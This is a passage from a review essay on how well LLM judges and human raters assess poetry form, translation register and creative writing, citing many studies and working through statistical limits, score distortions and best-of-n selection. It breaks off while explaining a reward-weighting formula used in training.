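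Models may also report differences in register that people don't notice. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) had two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B, compare the formality of 40 pairs of replies. A human panel rated 25 of the pairs equally formal. One model rated three pairs equally formal and the other rated none. On the 15 pairs where the panel judged one reply more formal, the models made the same choice 14 and 12 times. They detected most of the differences the panel noticed, so an inability to detect register does not explain their errors.

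Register is easier to miss when the score measures something else. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) studied romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, written in Latin letters as many Indians type them on their phones. They asked four models to rewrite 142 English questions and answers in this form. They measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each English answer and its romanized version, and native speakers gave a sample of the rewrites scores out of 12.

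GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.790 and 0.786 for similarity, while the native speakers gave them 10.73 and 9.30. The table breaks down the human marks.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (out of 3) | 2.49 | 2.05 | 0.44 |
| Grammar (out of 2) | 1.93 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Word choice (out of 2) | 1.97 | 1.70 | 0.27 |
| Usability (out of 3) | 2.40 | 2.15 | 0.25 |
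| Register (out of 2) | 1.94 | 1.73 | 0.21 |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to naturalness and register, but their figures support only naturalness, since register contributes the least of the five factors. Raters still noted problems with register more often than any other fault, especially in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its Hindi used Sanskrit-derived words such as "saanskritik mahatva" (cultural importance), which are far too formal for a casual chat.

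The similarity score could not penalise this, because a formal word and a casual one can mean the same thing. It gave a perfect 1.000 to answers that Qwen3.5 left in English instead of writing in Telugu, while the model's real attempts at romanized Telugu averaged 0.67. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, also found by manual analysis that automatic translation metrics handle register poorly, although the metrics agreed with human raters in most cases.

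The size of the gap is less certain than it looks, partly because only one person rated each language. The human averages come from 72 responses, which the researchers picked largely because they showed signs of trouble, while the similarity averages cover every response. The paper says the metric understated the gap by a factor of 357, but this figure divides a difference on a 12-point scale by a difference on a scale from 0 to 1. On the same scale, the ratio is about 30, and even that means little because similarity scores fall in a narrow range.

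The findings above don't test an LLM judge, but Sharma and colleagues also had a model score the sampled responses for reference. Its scores differed from the native speakers' by an average of about 4 points out of 12. In the most striking case, the model gave a Gemini response 10.4 and the native reader gave it 3. Sharma and colleagues don't say what the reader disliked, so the fault may not have been register. The average difference could also come partly from the model scoring every response too generously while still ranking them correctly.

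### Who rates, and by what method

Zhang and colleagues tested both human raters and automatic metrics on LITEVAL-CORPUS, a collection of 188 paragraphs from published books in English and German. The collection includes published human translations into English, German or Chinese, along with translations by nine machine systems. They assumed the published translation was the best and counted how often each rater preferred it to the strongest machine versions.

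| Rater | Method | Preferred the human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | Score from 0 to 6 | 94.4% |
| Students | Pick the best and worst | 82.1% |
| Students | Mark errors | 42.7% |
| Students | Score from 0 to 6 | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted for literature | Mark errors | at most 9.6% |

The first and fourth rows use the same scale, so expertise seems to account for most of the difference between them. Students did much better when they only had to choose between translations. The professional figure comes from a small sample, apparently about 17 paragraphs, but the gap is too wide for sample size to explain. Ties also count as failures, so the GPT-4o mini result doesn't mean that it preferred a machine version nine times out of ten.

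GPT-4o mini had the same weakness as GPT-5.2 in the Groningen study. Its agreement with the students' marks, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.44 to 0.50 for accuracy, depending on the language pair, but 0.15 to 0.30 for style. The professionals also objected to counting errors at all, since a literary translator may leave something out or change its meaning on purpose.

The choice of method therefore matters for the Groningen results, because GPT-5.2 had to list errors. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Mapping*, compared several methods on translations between Chinese and English. Their benchmark, MENT, covers social media posts, culturally specific texts, poetry and literary prose, and includes 1,900 translations of poetry. At least two annotators with degrees in translation scored each one from 0 to 4. For each judge, Tian and colleagues averaged several measures of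 agreement with the annotators into a composite out of 100. These are the results for poetry:

| Method | Composite |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one score from 0 to 100 | 77.9 |
| RATE, an agent that can search the web and compare translations | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o, listing errors | 71.9 |
| COMET | 61.8 |

The same model agreed more closely with people when it gave a single score than when it listed errors. The difference was larger for individual poems translated from Chinese, where the rank correlation was 0.61 for the single score and 0.44 for the error list. A judge like the Groningen one might have done better if it had given each translation a single score.

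RATE, which Tian and colleagues designed themselves, was the best method overall on the benchmark, with 80.4 against 77.2 for GPT-4o's single score. It can look up slang and historical allusions, but this background knowledge did not reliably make it a better judge of poems. On poetry, it did slightly better than the single score for translations from Chinese but worse for those from English.

GPT-4o's single score also agreed with the annotators at least as well on poetry as on the other three kinds of text, where its composites ranged from 75.0 to 77.6. This seems to contradict the idea that poems are especially hard to judge, but the composite measures order and correlation, so it would not detect a judge that scored every poem too high. *Poller* (2026), a paper on judging poetry, describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 graded translations of poems by the same rules as human raters. GPT-4's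 scores were far from theirs, and many were at or near full marks.

Gemini 3 Flash, a newer judge, did well at rating translations adapted to an audience. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), its ratings correlated with those of native speakers at above 0.86 in French and Indonesian, and at least 0.73 in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. Adapting to an audience involves register, so the result is encouraging there, but the ratings measured general translation quality and the test was not about poetry.

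The judge and the human raters can also agree closely because they ignored the same things. MENT's human scale covers fluency and understanding of the source, but not metre or rhyme. GPT-4o's prompt defined a score of 100 as "perfect meaning and grammar". One of the benchmark's examples is the opening of Shakespeare's Sonnet 7, three lines of pentameter in which "light" rhymes with "sight". Both annotators gave full marks to an unrhymed Chinese version with lines of 8, 15 and 12 characters.

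## Do human raters notice form themselves?

The annotators who gave full marks to an unrhymed Chinese version of Sonnet 7 may have noticed the missing rhyme but had nowhere to record it. It is harder to find out what readers notice without a prompt. The claim that people without literary training ignore metre comes from a 2018 experiment, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

### The *Deep-speare* stanzas

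*Deep-speare* describes a language model trained on sonnets, with one component that favours lines in iambic pentameter and another that makes the lines rhyme. The researchers showed paid crowd workers pairs of four-line stanzas, one by a machine and one by a human poet, and asked which was human. The workers were right 74.2% of the time when the machine was a basic language model, 67.2% with a stronger one, and 53.2% with the full program, which is close to guessing. The figure was still 53.2% without the pentameter component, and the researchers concluded that lay readers largely ignore metre.

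But removing the component may not have made the metre worse. A co-author who was a professor of English literature rated 120 stanzas from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from.

| Stanzas by | Metre | Rhyme | Readability | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic language model | 4.00 | 1.57 | 2.77 | 2.73 |
| Stronger language model | 4.07 | 1.53 | 3.10 | 2.93 |
| Full program | 4.10 | 4.43 | 2.70 | 2.90 |
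| Human poets | 3.87 | 4.10 | 4.80 | 4.37 |

The stronger language model had no pentameter component but averaged 4.07 for metre, against 4.10 for the full program, apparently because it had learned the metre from its training sonnets. The professor didn't rate the version that had rhyme but no pentameter component. If that version's lines were about as regular as the others', the crowd workers had no difference in metre to notice. Testing whether they notice metre would require stanzas with broken metre.

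The evidence on rhyme is better. Adding rhyme to the stronger model cut the workers' accuracy from 67.2% to 53.2%, so they had probably been using the missing rhymes to spot the machine's poems. They probably used other clues too, since their accuracy also differed between the two language models, neither of which rhymed well.

### Regular metre in weak poems

The professor's average mark for metre was 0.23 points higher for the full program than for the human poets. The standard error of that gap, calculated from the published spread of the marks, is √((0.91² + 1.12²)/30), or about 0.26. The gap is therefore too small to need the researchers' explanation that poets break the rules for effect, although poets do break them. By contrast, the poets' lead of 1.47 points for emotion is more than seven times its standard error.

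In this sample, the poets and the program therefore differed clearly in readability and emotion but not in metre. Judging quality by metrical regularity would have ranked them level. A strict count of irregular lines would be even more misleading, since most lines by Shakespeare and Milton depart from the metrical template somewhere.

*Shall I Compare Thee to a Machine-Written Sonnet?* (Benhardt, Hase and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that enforced regularity more strictly, choosing only words whose stresses and rhymes fitted the sonnet form according to a pronunciation dictionary. Its line "I get into the horn and calories" has ten syllables and passes the program's test for pentameter. In a contest organised by Dartmouth College's Neukom Institute, trained readers of sonnets had to tell the program's sonnets from human ones, and a majority were right in every case, though the program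 still won first prize. The readers are unlikely to have identified its sonnets by broken metre, so they presumably judged by the sense.

### Why lay raters preferred beginners' poems

In *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation* (2015), Lamb, Brown and Clarke tested whether a questionnaire could make up for a lack of expertise. They collected 90 short contemporary poems, which *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* later gave to LLM judges. Thirty came from *Poetry Magazine*, a leading American journal, and thirty from small online magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem. The other thirty came from the beginners' section of a critique forum, where moderators had told most of the writers to read introductory advice.

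Crowd workers in the United States rated the poems with one of four questionnaires, which together covered nine criteria. Each poem got 20 responses per questionnaire, and scores could range from −4 to 4.

| Criterion | *Poetry Magazine* | Small magazines | Beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.40 |
| Skill | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Writer understands how poetry works | 0.67 | 1.11 | 1.68 |
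| Resembles other poems | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| Novelty | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The raters scored the beginners' poems significantly higher than the professional poems from *Poetry Magazine* on six of the nine criteria, and significantly lower only on novelty. Random or careless marking would not produce such a consistent pattern, so the raters were responding to real differences between the poems. Lamb and colleagues think the professional poems were too hard to follow. They also assume that a leading magazine's editors choose better poems, which they admit is debatable.

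The other questions in a questionnaire also affected how raters marked a criterion. Two questionnaires contained the same pair of statements about whether the poem was good. The beginners led *Poetry Magazine* by 1.17 points in one and by 0.55 in the other, a lead that was not significant.

The criteria didn't include metre or rhyme, and the study doesn't report which poems had them, so the raters may partly have been rewarding a form they recognised. A second experiment came closer to testing form by comparing ten children's poems by established writers, such as Shel Silverstein, with ten by amateurs, some of whom made large mistakes in metre and rhyme. The established writers scored higher on eight of the nine criteria, but none of the differences was significant. The eight results also aren't independent, because raters who liked a poem tended to score it higher on almost every criterion.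 At most, lay raters gave a little credit for skill when the poems were easy to understand.

### ChatGPT's poems and the real poets

The best-known study of lay readers, by Porter and Machery (2024), appeared in *Scientific Reports* as *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They had ChatGPT-3.5 write short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five for each without choosing the best. According to the publisher's media release, *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*, 1,634 people then read ten poems each. All ten were either by one named poet or imitations of that poet, and the readers had to say which were real.

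The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. About nine in ten read poetry a few times a year at most, but the more experienced readers were not measurably more accurate.

A second group of 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities. Some were told that a human had written the poems, some that an AI had, and some nothing, according to Nature Asia. PsyPost's *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* reports that those told nothing preferred the AI poems and rated them higher on qualities including rhythm and beauty. Those told that the poems were AI-generated gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, regardless of who had written them. Human ratings are therefore a poor standard for an LLM judge when the raters have been told who wrote the poems.

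The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024) that the poems are easy to tell apart by their form. He set aside one "AI" poem that was really a passage of Chaucer and examined the other 49. All but two were in a regular alternating metre, and all but six rhymed AABB or ABAB. His proposed rule classifies a poem as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or four-line stanzas with one of those two rhyme schemes. It is right for about 88% of the poems in each group.

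Davis devised the rule after seeing the poems, and it fails on all five real Shakespeare sonnets. But it correctly cleared 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of English verse, so it isn't just fitted to this sample. The readers saw no labelled examples, so they could not have learned it.

Readers who noticed no differences between the poems would be right about half the time. These readers scored reliably below that, which suggests that they noticed real differences but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Porter and Machery think readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. Regular rhyme could have misled readers in the same way, if they took it as a sign of a human poet. The higher marks for the AI poems' rhythm fit this explanation, since nearly all of those poems had a steady beat. But readers may also have rated the rhythm highly just because they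 liked the poems.

Jen Benka, a former head of the Academy of American Poets, makes a related objection in Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death*. She argues that rhyme was the only clearly formal quality on the questionnaire and may have favoured ChatGPT in the results. Davis's list of the qualities omits rhyme, but rhyme could have raised the marks for rhythm and sound even if raters weren't asked about it separately.

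Davis accepts that readers can reasonably prefer a cheerful, simple poem, and suspects that more accessible poets, such as Tennyson or Frost, would have done better. These poets also often wrote in regular metre and rhyme. In Porter and Machery's sample, many of the difficult poems were also irregular, so the results can't show whether difficulty or irregularity put readers off. The ratings also cover few poems, since by Davis's account the second experiment used only ten of the original hundred.

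Readers who know more about poetry may not be better at spotting AI poems. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) had 16 people with some knowledge of English poetry and AI writing make 320 judgements on 180 poems. They were right 44.7% of the time. Three-quarters of the judgements were about AI poems, so answering "AI" every time would have scored 75%.

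The survey asked about clarity, literary devices, punctuation, grammar and originality, but not about metre or rhyme. The model Gemma 4 31B answered the same five questions and could also name another reason for its verdict. It correctly classified 90.0% of a larger set of 5,970 poems as human or AI. For the AI poems it identified correctly, its most common reason was a rigid, predictable rhyme scheme (36.7%). This was also its most common reason for the human poems it mistook for AI (30.1%). The model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but it did report noticing form even though the survey didn't ask about it.

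### When LLM judges side with lay raters

Stories in prose have no metre, so their ratings can show whether lay and expert raters differ for other reasons. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) uses 431 very short stories by people and by 60 models. Each story had to include three given words. Two experts and three LLM judges (versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) rated all the stories, and 96 lay raters covered 273 of them. The table gives average creativity marks on a five-point scale.

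| Raters | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Lay raters | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The lay raters and the LLM judges gave higher marks to stories with a greater variety of words, which favoured the AI stories. The experts' marks depended mainly on how much a story's content differed from that of other stories using the same three words.

The experts were graduate psychology students with creative writing experience. Their preference might reflect prejudice against AI as well as skill, because they correctly identified 94% of the authors as human or AI and could have marked down the stories they recognised as machine-written. But the lay raters correctly identified 81% and still preferred the AI stories.

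LLM judges do not always agree more with lay readers than with experts. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared LLM judges' scores with human ratings of 1,600 news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowd workers. The scores of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd workers'. The smallest model in the same family, 64 times smaller, reached only 0.13 with the experts, but its correlation with the crowd workers was almost the same as the larger model's.

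Each crowd worker's marks had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were not marking at random. Their marks depended on which news article a summary was about, and hardly at all on which program had written it. Even the experts' average predicted the crowd workers' marks no better than the judge did. Narayanan doesn't attribute the gap between the two groups to skill, because the experts also worked differently, seeing one another's marks before a second round.

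An agreement figure for a poetry judge therefore means little unless it comes with a description of the raters.

### How closely do experts agree?

Experts agree well on rhyme, and did so in all seven languages studied by Plecháč and colleagues. Their recognition of whole forms is less certain, since some of the literature scholars surveyed by Walsh and colleagues failed to identify a sonnet. We have no comparable figure for agreement on metre, because *Deep-speare* used a single expert and most poems in the Tang study and *POEMetric* were marked by only one.

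Agreement on quality varies widely. The two experts who rated the short stories had a reliability of 0.62 to 0.90, depending on the question, where 1 is perfect. The lay raters had a reliability of 0.43 to 0.71. Education alone doesn't produce agreement. Davis quotes George Orwell's account of an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards published in 1929, in which students commented on thirteen unsigned poems. Some admired a piece by Alfred Noyes that Orwell thought bombastic, and one felt only disgust at a sonnet by Donne. D. H. Lawrence's "The Piano" drew many sneers and some praise. Orwell was quoting the most startling comments, so the typical student may have been less erratic.

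Raters can also come to agree by discussing their marks. Before the experts on the news summaries saw one another's marks, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 in the second round. High agreement after discussion is weak evidence of how the raters would have judged separately.

The lowest agreement figure comes from Biswas and colleagues, whose paired readers classified only 35.7% of 140 poems the same way. That is hard to believe if the readers were choosing between "human" and "AI", because they used the two labels about equally often and would have agreed on about half the poems by chance. The survey never asked for an overall verdict, so the researchers must have derived one from the five ratings, perhaps with more than two possible outcomes. The figure probably reflects that procedure as much as the readers' taste.

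### The ceiling for a judge

Disagreement among experts limits how well any judge can match them. If R is the correlation between two experts' marks for the same poems, even a judge whose marks matched every poem's true quality would correlate at only √R with one expert, because each expert's marks contain error. Averaging k experts' marks raises their reliability from R to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), and the ceiling is the square root of that. With R at 0.5, the ceiling is 0.71 against one expert and 0.87 against the average of three. Both formulas assume the experts' errors are independent, which isn't true if they have discussed the poems.

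On the Tang poems, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.196 with the experts' marks for prosody. If we treat rank correlation like Pearson correlation, expert disagreement would limit the judges to 0.196 only if two experts' marks had a correlation of about 0.04. Experts could hardly disagree that much about poems with the wrong number of lines, so their disagreement isn't enough to explain the judges' low correlation.

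The ceiling is limited too, because it measures only whether raters are consistent. On the coherence of the news summaries, both panels' averages were reliable, at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd workers. By this test the panels were equally sound targets, yet their averages were almost uncorrelated. Ten readers who all ignored metre could still agree closely and set a very high ceiling for a judge of sonnets.

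### Which readers to use

Raters who judge whether a poem follows a requested form should be able to scan verse in the poem's language. Each should mark the lines independently, before comparing results or giving an overall score. Whether they like the poem is irrelevant. A patient student with a list of the rules is a better judge of form than a well-known poet who reads for a general impression. Lay readers can still count lines and catch many missing rhymes.

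Judging literary merit requires several experienced readers of poetry who don't know who wrote the poems. One professor or one magazine's editors would mostly reflect their own taste. Experienced readers may forgive a broken line that suits the poem or mark down a perfectly regular but empty one, so their overall marks are unsuitable for testing whether an LLM judge detects metre. Each reader's marks are worth keeping alongside the average, because a poem that divides good readers can have the same average as one they all find mediocre.

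When the goal is to predict what general readers will enjoy, the raters should come from the intended audience. A greeting-card company should ask people who buy cards, even if they prefer verse that *Poetry Magazine* would reject. An LLM judge that shares their preference would be accurate for that purpose, but that would not be a reason to trust its judgments of sonnets.

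## What happens to scores, rankings and training when a judge misses form?

A judge that misses broken metre scores some poems too high. The harm depends on which poems it overrates and how people use the scores.

### Three kinds of scoring error

Suppose experts give poems by models A, B and C average marks of 8, 6 and 4 out of ten, and model C scores lowest because its metre is broken. The table shows how three faulty judges might mark the same poems. The judge with a constant shift adds 2 to every expert mark. The judge with compression gives 8 plus a fifth of the expert mark. The selectively generous judge matches the experts except that it overlooks broken metre, so it gives model C 3 extra points.

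| Model | Experts | Constant shift | Compression | Selective generosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 9.6 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 9.2 | 6 |
| C (broken metre) | 4 | 6 | 8.8 | 7 |

The constant shift preserves the order and the gaps, so anyone who knows its size can subtract it. Compression also preserves the order, but it shrinks the gap between B and C from 2 points to 0.4. If the judge's random errors stay the same size, detecting a gap one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many poems. A judge that rounded to whole marks would give both B and C a 9. Selective generosity puts C ahead of B, and marking more poems would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

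The errors can overlap because scales have a maximum score. If the constant shift were 3 points, model A's score would rise to 11, but the scale stops at 10, so its lead over B would shrink.

Some of the poetry results fit these patterns. In *POEMetric*, the judge overrated the quality of every set of poems, which is mostly a shift. *Poller* reports that many of GPT-4's marks were at or near the maximum, which suggests compression. Ma and colleagues' judges scored Gemma and Qwen almost equally, which looks like selective generosity, since Gemma's main fault was its form.

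### Maths problems rewritten for Indian readers

In *DIWALI*, Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) had seven small models adapt American maths word problems to Indian culture. Five raters from different parts of India scored 50 rewrites per model from 0 to 5 for cultural relevance. Two LLM judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, scored the rewrites on the same scale.

| Rewrites by | Human raters | Llama judge | Mistral judge |
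|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.68 | 3.18 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.53 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.32 | 3.07 | 3.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.24 | 3.56 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.98 | 3.40 | 3.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.93 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.75 | 2.71 | 3.21 |

Both judges gave higher scores than the human raters, by an average of 1.1 and 1.2 points. They also used a narrower range of scores. The human averages span 1.93 points, while the Mistral judge's span only 0.18. It scored Llama 3.2 1B, which the human raters thought very poor, about the same as everything else.

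The judges also ranked the models differently from the human raters. Both judges put Mistral 7B first, while the human raters put it fourth. The judges' rankings correlate with the human ranking at 0.32 and 0.50, but with only seven models, neither correlation is clearly different from chance. The Mistral judge may have favoured Mistral's rewrites because they were its own, but the Llama judge favoured them by a wider margin, so self-preference can't be the whole explanation.

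One rewrite shows how a judge could be selectively generous. In the original, Billy sells DVDs on a Tuesday. Llama 3.1 changed Billy to Rohan and Tuesday to the festival of Diwali, but still had him selling CDs, which have nothing to do with Diwali. A judge that looked for Indian names and festivals would give this full credit, much as a judge that looks for the right theme may give full credit to a poem that doesn't scan. Sahoo and colleagues don't report the judges' marks for this example, so this is a guess. Both judges are also very small, and the human raters agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.21 and 0.59 depending on the model.

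### Stories that people found about equal

A larger judge showed all three errors on short stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories that people posted on Reddit and 100 written by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A mixed group of 115 people rated them from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written them. Llama 3.3 70B rated the same stories, scoring each quality in a separate call to limit the halo effect. The table gives five of the qualities.

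| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Human ratings showed a statistically significant difference on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the AI stories. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11. It also gave every AI story full marks on six of the qualities, including creativity and originality, so its scores on those six can't be used to rank the five models.

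The evidence that the judge is more generous to AI stories is less consistent than Tutone and colleagues suggest. On overall creativity, the judge scored human stories 1.74 points higher than people did, and AI stories 1.73 points higher. Its preference for AI stories was no larger than people's, and was statistically significant only because its scores hardly varied. The maximum score of 5 may have hidden a stronger preference. On novelty, where scores were further below the maximum, the judge scored human stories 1.17 points higher than people did, and AI stories 1.72 points higher. The 0.55-point difference is about three times its standard error.

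Llama wrote none of the stories, so the pattern is better described as a preference for machine-written text in general than as self-preference, the term Tutone and colleagues use. One possible reason is that the judge favors predictable prose, since its marks tended to fall as a text became less predictable to a language model. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) complicates that explanation. It compared how models write very short stories with how they choose between stories by others. It found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable stories when it acts as a judge.

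The comparison has some weaknesses. The human and AI stories answered different prompts, and each story received only 2.2 human ratings on average. Nine in ten raters were native Italian speakers, and those who read the human stories in Italian read Gemini's translations, which may have made the stories sound more like the AI ones.

Surge AI reports a clearer reversal, though the company runs a rival leaderboard and so has an interest in the result. It says that the automatic grader of EQ-Bench, a well-known ranking of models' creative writing, agreed with professional writers as little as 43% of the time, which is worse than choosing between two stories at random. In one case the grader preferred a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences, which a writer on Surge AI's panel called "excessive to the point of parody". The grader rated the other story higher for avoiding verbosity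 and "poetic overload", but rated the overwritten one higher on originality, writing quality and almost everything else, so its scores apparently reflected the overwriting but gave it too little weight.

### A judge that marked too low

Judges aren't always generous, as the marks for Portuguese essays and Arabic poems showed. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case. LLM judges scored 150 plots by human writers and 150 by language models, and a plot counted as creative if it got at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only 3 of the human plots and none of the machine plots passed. The human plots were supposed to count as creative and the machine plots weren't, so the judges were right 51% of the time.

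The same study shows that a bad pass mark need not mean a bad ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the judges, gave the human plots an average of 2.69 and the machine plots 2.02, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.55. If the marks are roughly normally distributed, a random human plot would score higher than a random machine plot about 76% of the time. A lower pass mark would have made Claude look much better. It was severe but preferred human writing, while Llama was lenient and preferred machine writing.

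However, Lu and colleagues had no human marks on the same scale. They treated all the human plots as creative and all the machine plots as uncreative, so the judge may look severe partly because it correctly gave low marks to some dull human plots.

They also report a correlation of only 0.159 between a judge's scores and human reviewers' scores, but for scientific papers rather than plots. The judge scored the contribution of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference from their introductions, while the reviewers had the whole paper. The best judge they tried reached 0.234. These correlations measure how closely the judges' ordering of the papers matched the reviewers', not how severely the judges scored.

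### Why adding judges may not help

Averaging several judges' scores can compensate for a bad judge if their errors are independent, because the errors then tend to cancel out. It helps much less if all the judges miss the same thing.

Suppose each judge's scores correlate at r with the experts' scores and at c with every other judge's. The average of k judges' scores then correlates with the experts' at r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c), which approaches r/√c as k grows. With r at 0.2, this limit is 0.45 if c is 0.2 but only 0.22 if c is 0.8, which is hardly better than a single judge. A panel is therefore less useful when its judges agree strongly with each other, unless each judge already agrees well with the experts.

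Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) test this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. They treat a judge's scores as a vector with one number per text, subtract the average, and measure the angle to the vector of human scores. Suppose a person gives three answers 2, 4 and 6, which becomes (−2, 0, 2). A judge that gives 7, 8 and 9 has the vector (−1, 0, 1), which points the same way, so the angle is zero even though the judge is generous and compresses the scale. A judge that gives 8, 5 and 8 has the vector (1, −2, 1), which is at 90° to the person's. The cosine of the angle is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, so the angle is unaffected by shift and compression and depends only on the relative pattern of the marks.

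The study covers 42 judges, 27 of which are retrained or otherwise adjusted versions of three models. The most informative results come from five judges, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, because only the texts they judged had three independent human raters. Those texts were 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

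| Quality | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Judge and person as a share of two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two qualities, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less well with people. Someone who saw only the agreement among judges would have concluded that they were as reliable as a human panel. The gap was much smaller for task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify.

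To compare the angles fairly, Mukherjee and colleagues set aside one human rater at a time and measured both that person and the judges against the average of the other two raters. The judges were further from that average than the person was, by 11.0° on linguistic acceptability, 9.3° on hallucinations and 4.3° on task quality.

Averaging all five judges reduced the angle on linguistic acceptability from 75.4° to 67.6°, closing about 70% of the gap to a single person's 64.4°. But each extra judge helped less than the one before, and Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reduce the angle only to 66.5°. On task quality, two judges were enough to beat a single person.

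They also trained three models as judges on human ratings of answers to health questions. The spread of the judges' marks was about a third of the human spread before training and slightly larger than it afterwards. The angle hardly changed, from 87.7° to 87.1°. Training removed the compression but left the judges almost as bad at telling which answers people preferred.

The comparison between subjective and verifiable qualities includes only one quality classed as verifiable, although whether an answer contains invented facts is arguably verifiable too. The gap between the judges' agreement with one another and their agreement with people also varied widely by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu.

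Metre is closer to task quality than to taste because it can be checked, so these results are encouraging for poetry, but only if judges check it. The judges in the Tang study agreed closely on prosody while overlooking Gemma's wrong line counts, so adding a seventh judge of the same kind would probably have changed little.

### Picking the best of several drafts

People also use judges for best-of-n selection, where a model writes n drafts and the judge's highest-scoring draft is kept. A constant shift in scores does no harm here because it raises every draft equally, but a judge that misses form can choose a draft that fails in form over one that gets it right.

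Suppose one draft in four scans, and the judge's score has nothing to do with metre. The winning draft will scan one time in four, whether the judge chooses from two drafts or two hundred. A judge that recognised metre could pick a draft that scans whenever there was one. With n drafts, the probability of that is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, or about 90% for eight drafts. If drafts that scan also tend to have slightly awkward wording, and the judge marks them down for it, choosing from more drafts would make the winner less likely to scan.

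This assumes that drafts with better imagery or language don't also tend to have better form. *CCiV* (2026) supports that assumption for Chinese *ci*, lyrics written to the pattern of a set tune. It tested 17 models on 30 of these patterns and found that formal correctness and artistic quality were only weakly aligned. A judge that chose among these poems for beauty alone would therefore do little to select for correct form, and vice versa.

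LLM judges have trouble choosing the better text even when metre is not involved. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 1,133 sets of four stories, each with one preferred story. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, picked it 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Four other LLMs had voted on most of the preferred stories before people checked them, so the figure partly measures agreement among models.

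Xia and colleagues also tested reward models, which are trained to score texts as a stand-in for human preference. One picked the preferred story only 14.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. Existing reward models tended to favour machine-written stories over human ones. The researchers' own reward model, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, picked the preferred story 75.0% of the time.

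### Training on a judge's score

When a judge's score is the training reward, the flaws the judge misses can affect every poem the model writes afterwards. In a common method, the model writes a group of drafts for the same request, and training makes the drafts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Training therefore depends on how the rewards differ within the group.

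In the version from Hernandez and colleagues, each draft in a group of M gets a weight wᵢ = exp(Rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ/τ), where Rᵢ is the draft's reward and τ controls how strongly the method favours the best drafts. The training signal for a draft is M·wᵢ − 1, and a positive value makes the draft more likely.

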